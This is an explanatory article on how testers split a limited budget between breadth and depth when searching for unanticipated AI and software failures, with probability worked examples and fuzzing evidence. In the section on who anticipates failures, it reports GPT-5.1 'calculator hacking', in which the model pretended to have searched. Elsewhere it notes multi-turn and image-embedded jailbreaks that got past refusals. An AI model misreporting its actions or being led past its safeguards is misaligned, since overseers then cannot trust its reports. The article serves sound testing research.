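# Breadth and depth in the search for unanticipated AI failures

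## Unanticipated failures, breadth and depth

Before a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system, testers run it on chosen inputs and look for behaviour that could do harm. Much of this testing is for problems they already have in mind, such as a chatbot that gives out private data or a driverless car that brakes too late. Failures nobody on the team has thought of are harder to find. Time and money are limited, so the team has to choose between trying many different situations briefly and investigating a few thoroughly.

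Machines now do much of the searching for failures. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Scenario generation does something similar for driverless cars, with traffic situations as the inputs. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, and language models are now often used as the attacker. Hazard analysis is older and mostly done by people, who follow a structured procedure to list what could go wrong, usually before the system runs. In any test, the generator is the person, program or model that produces the cases. The judge, which software testers call an oracle, is the person, rule or model that decides whether the outcome is a failure. The target is the system being tested.

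### What counts as a failure

In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to settle the vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. The cause of a failure is a fault, such as a wrong line of code. A fault may put the system into a wrong internal state, which they call an error, but many errors never cause a failure. A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong, so a thousand crashes of the same kind are one failure mode.

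They also allow for a system that meets its specification and still fails because the specification described the job badly. This matters for AI because nobody has written a complete specification of a good chatbot, so a tester who sees something odd often has to work out whether it is a failure.

Suppose a railway company runs a chat assistant that answers questions about tickets and can issue refunds. Nobody knows that if a passenger receives a refund and then switches from English to Welsh in the same conversation, the assistant pays the refund again about one time in twenty. The company's test plan covers forty topics, all in English, and doesn't include switching languages or paying a refund twice.

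The double refund is an unanticipated failure mode, meaning that it wasn't in any of the testers' lists, test plans or threat models (written accounts of who might attack or misuse a system, and how). Ordinary test suites miss such failures "because no one thought to test for them", according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses.

Whether a failure counts as new depends partly on the team's rule for counting. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe three possible rules. A team can keep a fixed list of categories and call a failure new when its category has not come up before. If the railway's list had an entry for "wrong refund", and the team had already seen one, the double payment would not count as new. A team can also call a failure new if the fixes already in place would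 not stop it. If the existing fix checks that the passenger is entitled to a refund, the double payment is new, because she is entitled to one and would pass the check. Or the team can measure how closely a failure resembles earlier ones and treat anything sufficiently different as new. The rule about fixes looks the most useful for a search meant to avoid surprises, because it counts a failure as new when the team would need another fix to prevent it.

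### Unanticipated by whom

American defence engineers were sorting their problems into "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases famous in 2002. A known unknown is a question people know they have not answered. For example, the railway's testers may not know how often the assistant misquotes a fare, but they know to check. An unknown unknown is a question people have not thought to ask.

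Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, divides extreme surprises more finely into three kinds: unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" that other people know about and we do not, and events that people considered but judged so improbable that they did not believe they would happen. Aven argues that these call for different measures. In the railway example, if the supplier of the underlying model has already seen assistants lose track of a payment after a change of language, the testers could learn of the problem by asking the supplier. If a tester once suggested the problem and a colleague dismissed it as far-fetched, the team needs to re-examine its probability estimates. Discovery depends entirely on searching only when the tester, the developer and the rest of the field are all unaware of the problem. A team cannot tell in advance which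 of these situations it is in.

The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The paper classes this as a new form of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Researchers had known about reward hacking for years, but this form of it was new. Many AI surprises are probably similar, in that the particular behaviour is unexpected but belongs to a known type of failure.

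### Why nobody can test everything

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra overstated slightly when he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, if a function accepts only a small, finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all.

Language models are not in that position. Consider prompts exactly 20 words long, from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. Each position can hold any of the 1,000 words, which gives

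1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ prompts.

A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ prompts of 20 words, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10⁴³ years to try them all. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten of the 1,000 words make sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts remain, and the same machine would need about 3,000 years. Real users write longer messages with a larger vocabulary, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

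Testers get round this by grouping similar inputs or situations into regions and testing a few points in each, hoping the results are typical of the rest. They then often report coverage, the share of some listed set (lines of code, topics, scenario types) that the tests have touched. The railway's team can reach 100% coverage of its forty topics and still miss the double refund, because language switching is not on the list.

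### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the number of different regions that a search visits. Depth is the effort that it spends in one of them.

For an ordinary program, breadth means testing different functions and branches of the code, and depth means trying many values, or longer sequences of operations, in the same part. In the software-testing lecture notes *Faults, Errors, Failures*, Praphamontripong (2026) gives a small program that should count the zeros in a list but mistakenly starts from the second item. It correctly returns 1 for the list 4, 6, 0, but wrongly returns 0 for 0, 4, 6. The first test passes even though it runs every line of the counting code, so a tester who stopped at full line coverage could easily miss the fault. The second test exposes the fault without ever running the line that adds to the count.

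With a driverless car, a broad search would include motorway merges, roadworks and a child stepping out between parked cars. A deep search would test only the case of the child and vary the speed, the distance, the light and the moment she appears.

For a language model, breadth covers topics, languages, types of user and tasks. Testers use "depth" for several kinds of effort.

Testers can also sample the same prompt many times, since the answers vary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested whether an image generator drew secretaries and bosses according to gender stereotypes. A single picture would have told them almost nothing, so they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders by hand.

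They can also continue the conversation for more turns. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one message but comply after a long exchange that hides its purpose. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 researchers in the field, of whom 19 focused on single-turn interactions and only three described multi-turn approaches. The sample is small, and companies may test differently, but the result suggests researchers have neglected this kind of depth.

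Tool use adds another kind of depth. When a model works as an agent, editing files and sending requests over a network, one run can involve hundreds of actions that depend on the world outside the conversation. Testing these runs in depth requires a convincing simulation of that world, which takes a lot of work to build. Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the tools' responses, then asked a third to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the simulator had access to material such as the original conversation and the code the agent was working on.

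Finally, a tester can investigate by noticing something strange, guessing at the cause, and changing one thing to see whether the guess holds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the instructions appeared as text inside an image. Comparing the two ways of asking revealed this difference, which repeating the typed request would never have done. People used to do this kind of investigation, but developers now also build auditing agents, which are AI agents that investigate another model over many steps and report what they find.

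These kinds of depth are poor substitutes for each other. A thousand samples of a one-message prompt will not expose a failure that needs ten turns. A good result on a broad test is also weak evidence of how a model performs in depth. *DepthCharge* (2026) compared the knowledge of four models, and the model that ranked second on two broad question sets fell to fourth under sustained follow-up questions, while the fourth-ranked model rose to second. This does not prove much, because the comparison covered only four models and tested knowledge rather than safety. But the same division between breadth and depth appears in *CART* (2026), where an automated system used one model to attack another over 49 runs, adapting to a judge's scores. Retrieving varied cases provided breadth, with mostly moderate results, and adding context or pressure provided depth.

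### Three ways to miss a failure

Software testers have a model of what must happen before anyone sees a failure. In Praphamontripong's version, the test must reach the fault, the fault must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must carry through to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. The last condition was added later, according to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), because an automated test can produce a failure but check something else.

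A language model has no single faulty line of code for a test to reach, so the checklist does not apply exactly. It still suggests three ways a search can miss a failure, and all three can happen with the railway assistant.

The search may never cover the region where the failure occurs. All forty topics are in English, so the double refund cannot occur, and running the same plan a hundred times would not change that. One remedy is to use real conversations instead of relying on testers' imaginations. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply, so the tests include whatever users happen to do, including switching languages. Rare situations are still a problem. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is a little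 under one in ten.

The search may test the region too shallowly. Suppose a tester thinks of switching languages, asks about a timetable in English and then in Welsh, and gets two good answers. No refund came before the switch, so there was none to pay twice. A more careful tester requests a refund and then continues in Welsh, but tries this only once. The failure occurs in one in twenty such conversations, so this tester has a 95% chance of missing it and recording a pass.

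A search may also produce a failure that nobody recognises. The team now runs forty long conversations that include a refund and a switch of language, and in two of them the assistant pays the refund twice. Another language model judges the conversations, with instructions to look for rudeness, false statements and leaks of personal data. It passes a polite message in correct Welsh confirming that the refund has gone through. The second payment is recorded in the accounts, but no one checks them. More tests of any kind would not help, because the team already has the evidence.

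### Two claims about automation

Some researchers and developers think automation reduces the problem, because automated testing can cover far more areas than people can and repeat each test often enough to catch intermittent failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their testing software let them examine much more of the range of risks than they could have manually. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that an automated review of their simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before release.

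Others claim that automation makes the problem worse because it adds more tests for failures its makers had already imagined, and they then conclude from the number of passed tests that little is left to find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. They argue that the instructions limit which harms can come up, so that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that red teaming has narrowed to flaws in the model and neglects the people and systems around it.

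## Dividing a fixed test budget

Automated tests cost little, but no team can run an unlimited number of them, so it has to decide how to divide them. Basic probability is enough to compare the main options, and the comparison favours breadth unless the team has a particular reason to go deep.

### The chance of catching a failure

Suppose a region contains a failure, and let p be its failure rate, the chance that a single test there triggers the failure. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one exposes the failure is

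1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The railway assistant issues a double refund in one suitable conversation out of twenty, so p is 0.05. A tester who runs 14 such conversations has about a 50% chance of catching the failure, but needs 59 for a 95% chance.

Each extra test adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. The nth test matters only if all the earlier ones found nothing, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When p is 0.1, the first test adds ten percentage points, the tenth adds about four and the hundredth adds almost nothing. The chance of detection therefore follows a concave curve, which keeps rising but flattens as the number of tests grows.

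If the testers have no reason to suspect one region more than another, and starting work in a new region takes no extra effort, concavity makes an even spread of tests the best plan. Moving a test from a region with many tests to one with few gives up a small gain for a larger one, so the team can keep improving the plan this way until the tests are spread evenly. The testers don't need to know p for this, because an average of concave curves is also concave.

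In this example, a team has 10,000 tests to divide among 1,000 regions, one of which contains a failure. It could run ten tests in every region, or pick 100 regions at random and run 100 tests in each. The second plan has a one-in-ten chance of including the faulty region. The table gives the chance of catching the failure under these two plans and two others.

| Plan | Failure rate 1 in 10 | Failure rate 1 in 100 | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 |
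|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests in each of 1,000 regions | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 tests in each of 500 regions | 44% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 tests in each of 100 regions | 10% | 6.3% | 0.95% |
| 1,000 tests in each of 10 regions | 1% | 1.0% | 0.63% |

With a failure rate of one in ten, breadth is much better. A team that runs 100 tests in the faulty region is almost certain to see the failure, but nine times out of ten the 100 regions it picks don't include that one. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the two plans are nearly equal, each with about a 1% chance of finding the failure. When a failure is that rare, 100 tests in the faulty region are nearly ten times as likely to reveal it as ten tests, which almost makes up for the one-in-ten chance of picking that region. Going deep therefore loses very little but gains nothing, and the team needs more tests or better information to improve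 its chances.

All these figures hold only if the failure lies in one of the 1,000 regions. If it lies outside them, as the double refund lies outside the railway team's forty topics, testers will not find it however they divide the budget.

### When depth pays

Some failures can occur only after a test has run long enough. Suppose the budget is 10,000 turns of conversation and the failure always takes exactly 20 turns to appear. Testing each of the 1,000 regions for 10 turns will find nothing, while testing 500 of them for 20 turns will find the failure half the time, because it covers half the regions.

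Once the conversations are long enough, breadth again has a slight advantage. If the failure appears in only one in twenty of the 20-turn conversations, a single conversation in each of 500 regions finds it 2.5% of the time, and five conversations in each of 100 regions find it 2.3% of the time. But nobody knows how long a conversation must be to reveal an unanticipated failure. A team could hedge by spending half its turns on five-turn conversations in every region and the other half on 20-turn conversations in 250 regions. It would then have a 25% chance of catching a failure that reliably appears at turn 20.

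Set-up work, such as building a simulation for an AI agent, also favours depth. Suppose preparing a region uses as much of the budget as 100 tests. With the same budget of 10,000 tests and a failure rate of one in ten, a team that runs one test per region can cover only 99 regions and succeeds about 1% of the time. Its best plan is 25 tests in each of 80 regions, which succeeds 7.4% of the time. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the best plan is roughly 420 tests in each of 19 regions.

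A good guess about where to look can matter more than either of these. Suppose the testers correctly believe that there is a 50% chance that the failure lies in a particular group of 100 regions. If the failure rate is one in 1,000, putting the whole budget into that group raises the chance of success from 1% to 4.8%. If the failure rate is one in ten, doing so lowers the chance from 65% to 50%. The testers would then do better to run 28 tests in each suspected region and eight in each of the others, for a 76% chance. They only need to be right that something in those regions is likely to go wrong, even if they haven't thought of the failure itself.

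The last reason to go deep is that an early result may show where to look next. For example, a test in the faulty region might have a 50% chance of producing an odd reply, short of an actual failure, compared with 2% in a sound region. The team runs one test in every region, finds about 21 with odd replies, and divides its remaining 9,000 tests among them. Even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, this plan succeeds about 17% of the time. If odd replies were no more common in the faulty region, it would succeed 0.8% of the time, only slightly worse than the 1% for an even spread. A weak clue is therefore worth following when an even spread is so unlikely to succeed.

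### Random tests against planned ones

Software testers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1970s. They can divide the possible inputs into regions and take some tests from each, which is called partition testing, or draw inputs from the whole space, which is called random testing. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the dispute to two classic books of the time. Glenford Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for the final testing of a program.

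In 1984, Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare partition testing with random testing. They divided a program's inputs into 25 or 50 regions and compared one test in each region with the same number of random tests. In each region, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing did better, but so slightly that 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests. Since dividing up the inputs takes work, finding a fault could easily take less work overall with random testing.

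Choosing 10,000 tests at random works almost as well as running exactly ten in each of 1,000 regions. If the regions are equally large and the faulty one fails one test in ten, each random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Ten thousand random tests therefore catch the failure 63% of the time, against 65% for ten tests per region. Random selection puts about ten tests in most regions anyway. Planning helps more when there is only one test for each region. If one region fails on every input, 1,000 tests planned as one per region are certain to find it, while 1,000 random tests miss it 37% of the time.

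Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, looked for conditions in which partition testing would do much better than random testing. When they varied the number of regions, the tests in each, and the share of regions that were faulty, random testing was at least 80% as effective. That figure fell to 77% when they made the failure-prone regions small, so that random tests seldom landed there. They concluded that partition testing does better only by putting extra tests where failures are likely. It made little difference whether all the inputs in a region behaved alike, although testers had thought this was the whole point of a good partition.

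They recommended a method they called "suspicion testing", in which the tester gives extra attention to code that the least experienced programmer wrote, code that has failed before or changed late in the project, and code that makes one of its designers uneasy. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a tool the developers added the week before release, or a language with little training data. This is a way of searching for unanticipated failures, because an uneasy designer often cannot say what will go wrong.

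Hamlet and Taylor acknowledge a weakness in the simulations. The imaginary programs in Duran and Ntafos's set-up failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) later argued that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong.

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) used proof where earlier work had used simulation. According to Chen and colleagues, it showed that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing, depending on whether the partition groups the failing inputs together.

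Splitting a fixed number of tests evenly between regions can lower or raise the chance of finding a failure. In a small example, a program accepts 1,000 inputs, which a tester divides into a region of 100 and a region of 900. Ninety inputs fail, all in the large region. Ten tests chosen at random from all the inputs catch a failure 61% of the time. Five tests in each region catch one only 41% of the time, because half the tests go to a region with no failures. If the 90 failing inputs are in the small region instead, the five tests there are practically certain to catch one.

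Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing never does worse than random testing if the regions are equally large and get equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to regions of different sizes, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. They also proved that no other rule for dividing the tests guarantees this for every program. In the example, the proportional rule puts one test in the small region and nine in the large one. This does very slightly better than random testing when the failures are in the large region, and succeeds 90% of the time when they are in the small one.

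The case for proportional sampling rests on different assumptions from the earlier case for equal numbers of tests in every region. Equal numbers are best if every region is equally likely to contain a failure, whatever its size. Proportional sampling suits a tester who knows nothing about where the failing inputs lie and wants to be sure of doing at least as well as random testing.

The guarantee is modest. Ntafos objected in 1998 that exact proportions may require an enormous number of tests and that the gain over random testing is usually small. Chen and colleagues reply that approximate proportions are enough. They suggest running one test in every region, then giving each further test to the region with the lowest ratio of tests to size. They also stress that they never claimed the method was the best possible. In experiments on published programs with planted errors, a version with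 equal-sized regions and one test in each beat random testing by about 7.5% on average.

Spreading tests out can do better than that when failing inputs lie close together, as they often do. In adaptive random testing, the tester generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all the tests so far. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, the method found the first failure with far fewer tests in nine of twelve programs, sometimes half as many. In the other three, the failing inputs were scattered and the method made no clear difference.

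The theory is hard to apply exactly to a chatbot because nobody can measure the size of a region of conversations. A team could use each region's share of real traffic instead, but it would then hardly test the rare situations where unexpected failures may occur. A random sample of real conversations can also include situations missing from the testers' list. The theory leaves out this advantage of random testing because it assumes that the regions cover every possible input.

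### When a planned test costs more

So far every test has taken the same amount of time. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) compare a quick random tester with a slower, systematic one. They divide a program's inputs into k regions and assume that the program either works on every input in a region or fails on all of them. The random tester takes one unit of time per test and may test the same region repeatedly. The systematic tester never tests a region twice, but it has to analyse the program to avoid repeats, so it takes c units per test.

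They measure progress by the share of all inputs that lie in regions the tester has already visited, and call this share x the degree of confidence. If no test has failed by then, the program works on at least that share of its inputs. The systematic tester makes steady progress and on average reaches n/(ck) after n units of time. The random tester starts faster but slows down, because more and more tests land in regions it has already seen. If the regions are equally large, it reaches

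x = 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

With 100 regions and a systematic test that takes twice as long as a random one, the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time and the systematic tester 40%. Both reach about 80% after 160 units, after which the systematic tester is ahead.

The next step is to find how slow a systematic test can be before the random tester reaches the target first. With equal regions, the systematic tester needs xck units of time and the random tester needs about −k ln(1 − x), so they finish together when c = −ln(1 − x)/x. For a target of 90%, that is about 2.6. For regions of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper limit that depends only on the target:

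c = 1/(ex − ex²), where e ≈ 2.718.

At x = 0.9 the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing is expected to reach 90% first. Staying under the limit does not guarantee that systematic testing will reach the target first. For a target of 99% the formula gives 37, but in the simulations the true break-even point was never above 7. If a systematic tool's analysis takes longer for larger programs, there is always some program large enough that random testing is expected to reach the target first.

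Systematic testing can find more faults than random testing in a fixed time when some faults are in tiny regions. In one set of simulations, a few regions covered nearly all the inputs and most of the 1,000 regions covered less than a millionth each. Ten thousand random tests found fewer than three of the 20 faults on average, and the systematic tester could have taken up to 100 times as long per test and still found as many faults. This is probably closer to what a team faces when looking for surprises in a mature system, since ordinary use has already exposed many of the faults in the large regions.

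The systematic tester in this model is an ideal, though, because it knows where every region begins and ends. Nobody knows that for a real program, let alone for a failure no one has imagined. Böhme and Paul accept that real tools will revisit some regions and miss others, and that each new region usually takes longer to reach than the last, so they have even less time for each test. The model also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, so that one test shows whether a region contains a failure. One test could miss the double refund, which appears only now and then. The figure of 41 milliseconds therefore means little for language models, but the trade-off between fast tests that repeat earlier ones and slow tests that don't still applies.

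Böhme and Paul use this trade-off to design a hybrid method. It starts with random tests and records how long each new region takes to appear, then fits a curve to these lengthening gaps to predict the wait for the next discovery. The expected wait is one divided by the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test reveals a new region. When the expected wait is longer than c, the hybrid switches to systematic testing. If the regions are equally large and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one, the hybrid switches after random tests have found 80% of the regions. In simulations, it usually outperformed both random and systematic testing, and where most regions were tiny, it did about as well as the better of the two.

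A team testing a language model could run quick, varied prompts until they stop turning up new behaviour, and only then start long investigations. In fuzzing, too, each new discovery takes more work than the last, so a rule like this seems better than switching on a date set in advance. The rule only works if the team notices new behaviour, which is harder with conversations than with program code.

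### Choosing the best of many options

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a different model of breadth and depth, which leads to nearly the opposite advice. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, consider someone who must pick one option from many. Their example is a student looking for the most promising field of research, who can take one course in each of many subjects or several courses in a few.

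Each option has an unknown probability of success. The student has a fixed number of samples, called the capacity, and must assign all of them before seeing any results. Each sample is a success or a failure, and the student then picks the option that looks best. If every probability of success is equally likely beforehand, an option with s successes in L samples has an estimated success rate of (s + 1)/(L + 2).

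With a capacity of 100, the student could sample 100 options once each. About half would succeed, and the student would have no way to tell the successes apart. Each would have an estimated success rate of 2/3, so picking any one of them would give about 67% on average. Sampling ten options ten times each shows much more clearly which is best, and the winner's success rate averages about 87%, according to the paper's formula. Putting all 100 samples into one option leaves the student with no alternative to choose, so the average is 50%.

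The best plan changes abruptly as capacity grows. Up to a capacity of about five, the student should sample as many options as possible, once each. Above that, if the samples are shared equally among the options chosen, the best number of options is roughly the square root of the capacity, so a student with 100 times the capacity should sample only about ten times as many options. When good options are rare, the change comes at a higher capacity, around ten in the case that Moreno-Bote and colleagues liken to a needle in a haystack. As good options become rarer still, pure breadth remains best up to even higher capacities.

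*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2021) studies a related model in which the student can divide time as finely as they like. With little capacity, the best number of options is exactly five. With more capacity, the number rises, but more slowly than the capacity does. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* deals with decisions that branch, as a conversation does. When good outcomes are common, the best plan is to consider two branches at each step and go as deep as possible.

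Under the square-root rule, a tester with the budget of 10,000 tests would run 100 tests in each of 100 regions. With a failure rate of one in ten, this plan succeeds 10% of the time, while an even spread succeeds 65% of the time.

The rule fails here because the student needs only one good option. The student can leave 90 fields of research unexplored, some of them surely excellent, and lose little as long as one of the other ten is excellent too. A company that leaves 90% of its regions untested will release whatever failures are in them, even if it finds different failures elsewhere. The student also needs repeated samples to tell a good option from a slightly better one. A tester who has seen the assistant pay a refund twice already knows that it can happen, and needs more samples only to learn how often or why.

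The model does fit some of a tester's decisions. A red team looking for the single most reliable way past an AI's safeguards is choosing a best option, as is a manager who can investigate only one of thirty unusual results. In those cases it makes sense to examine a few candidates thoroughly, but it would be a mistake to plan the whole search that way.

### Changing the plan along the way

Most of these plans divide the budget in advance, but a real team can adjust as results come in. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also tested a version where the student samples in waves. The first wave tries many options once, and each later wave returns only to those with the most successes so far. The best wave plans covered more options than the fixed plans and sampled the leading ones more deeply. But the improvement was small, since the simple square-root rule came within 9% of the best wave plan.

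Adapting the test plan to early results helps a search for failures only if those results are informative, and a pass is barely informative when failures are rare. If a region fails one test in ten, ten tests will all pass about a third of the time, so ten passes are mild evidence that the region is sound. If it fails one test in 1,000, ten tests will all pass 99% of the time, so ten passes are almost no evidence. Until a test fails, the best adaptive plan is to run the next test in whichever region has had the fewest.

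The team can do better if it records more than passes and failures. If a judge also scores how close each reply came to a failure, or flags anything unusual, the team can use those results to decide which regions to return to first. Returning to the 21 odd-looking regions, for example, raised the chance of success from 1% to 17%. It is also wise to keep part of the budget for regions that showed nothing, because a failure like the double refund may give no warning.

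## Fuzzing and bug hunting in software

Fuzzing suits the search for unanticipated failures because a crash is a fault whatever caused it, so nobody has to describe the failure beforehand. Researchers have used the technique since 1990, so there is a long record of which bugs a broad automated search finds and which it misses. Even tests that pass provide useful information, because fuzzers record which code each test runs.

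### How the fuzzing loop works

A developer first has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. For a video library, the harness might pass each input to the decoder as if it were a video file. The developer then compiles the library with extra instructions that record which parts of the code run. AFL and LibFuzzer, two of the most popular fuzzers, use these records to guide the search, which is called coverage-guided fuzzing.

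The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, such as short, valid videos. It picks a seed and mutates it by changing, deleting or copying bytes at random places. Then it runs the program on the result, usually for a few milliseconds. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a developer to examine. If the program doesn't crash but runs code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its seeds. It discards nearly all other inputs, picks another seed and repeats the loop, sometimes for months.

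Keeping the inputs that reach new code can save an enormous number of tests. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, tries to get past the check.

Now suppose the program compares the bytes one at a time. An input with the correct first byte reaches the code that checks the second, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. If each mutation gives one of the four bytes a random value, each correct byte takes about 1,000 tries, and all four take about 4,000. The fuzzer loses this advantage if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because a file with three correct bytes then triggers the same code as a file with none.

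The loop favours breadth because it keeps only inputs that reach new code. It also adds some depth, because the fuzzer can start from those inputs to reach code further inside the program.

### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, estimated how much it helps to run a fuzzer on more machines when it stops finding bugs. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer on nearly 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. They then rescaled the recorded times, so that a discovery after 64 minutes on one machine counts as a discovery after one minute on 64 machines. This method assumes that all the machines share every useful input instantly, so more machines would be needed in practice.

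Extra machines find the same bugs proportionally faster. In a benchmark of 25 programs, going from one machine to 512 cut the time to expose the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. Finding additional bugs is much harder. Each doubling of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries, so the computing power needed for each new one rose exponentially. Some results were worse; on the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

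Böhme and Falk give the example of a company whose 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. The company then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The reason is that some bugs are vastly rarer than others. If a random test has a chance pᵢ of triggering bug i, the expected number of different bugs found after n tests is

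S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

which adds up the chances of having triggered each bug at least once. After n tests, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the bugs that occur much more often than once in n tests, and has almost certainly missed the much rarer ones. Doubling n mostly adds the few bugs near the boundary.

In a hypothetical program with 32 bugs, the most common bug appears in half of all tests, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on. A thousand tests would find about 10 of these bugs, a million about 20, and a billion about 30. Böhme and Falk simulated bugs with roughly this distribution and got curves that closely resembled their measurements. The law depends on this distribution. If all the remaining bugs were equally rare, twice as many machines would find about twice as many of them, until few were left.

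The evidence is less direct for unknown bugs, which matter most here, because each program in the vulnerability benchmark contained a bug that researchers already knew about. Extending the claim to unknown bugs is a reasonable extrapolation, since the number of new pieces of code reached followed the same pattern across hundreds of programs. The formula applies exactly only to fuzzers that ignore coverage, so for AFL and LibFuzzer the law rests on the measurements.

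A company with spare machines would therefore benefit from using them on programs that nobody has fuzzed, where most of the bugs take relatively little effort to find. One security researcher who commented on the results concluded that "fuzzing everything a little" is worthwhile. Another pointed out that a better fuzzer can make bugs easier to find. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format wastes fewer tests on files the program rejects immediately, so a test's chance of finding a particular bug may rise from one in a billion to one in a million. That could help as much as having a thousand times more machines.

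### A decade of OSS-Fuzz

Since December 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. After five months, it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 17 vulnerabilities in the video library FFmpeg (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, the total had reached over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the service's project page.

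*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million of the service's sessions on 878 projects. Sessions typically run for about ten minutes a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share fell below 5%, and it then stayed around 2% for thousands of sessions.

The steep start fits the exponential law, but the long plateau does not. If each doubling of the sessions found the same number of bugs, session 1,000 would be about a tenth as productive as session 100. Developers keep adding code, which probably explains the plateau. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. The service's continuing success may therefore come more from searching new code than from searching old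 code more deeply.

The coverage figures fit this explanation. In sessions that found a bug, coverage rose 52% of the time and fell 28% of the time. In sessions that found nothing, it stayed exactly the same 61% of the time. A fall in coverage often means developers have added a lot of code that the fuzzer doesn't yet reach. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a team should test hardest after a large change.

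Even a service this large leaves big gaps. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library, after OSS-Fuzz had tested it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, while OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139. GStreamer's harnesses reached about 19% of its code, and more computing time would have done little for the rest because they gave the fuzzer no way to reach it.

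Other gaps were in code outside the scope people had chosen for the test. OSS-Fuzz covered about 60% of the PDF library Poppler. The document viewer Evince, which uses Poppler, also installed a library for an old format called DjVu, which OSS-Fuzz didn't include. The same GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in that library.

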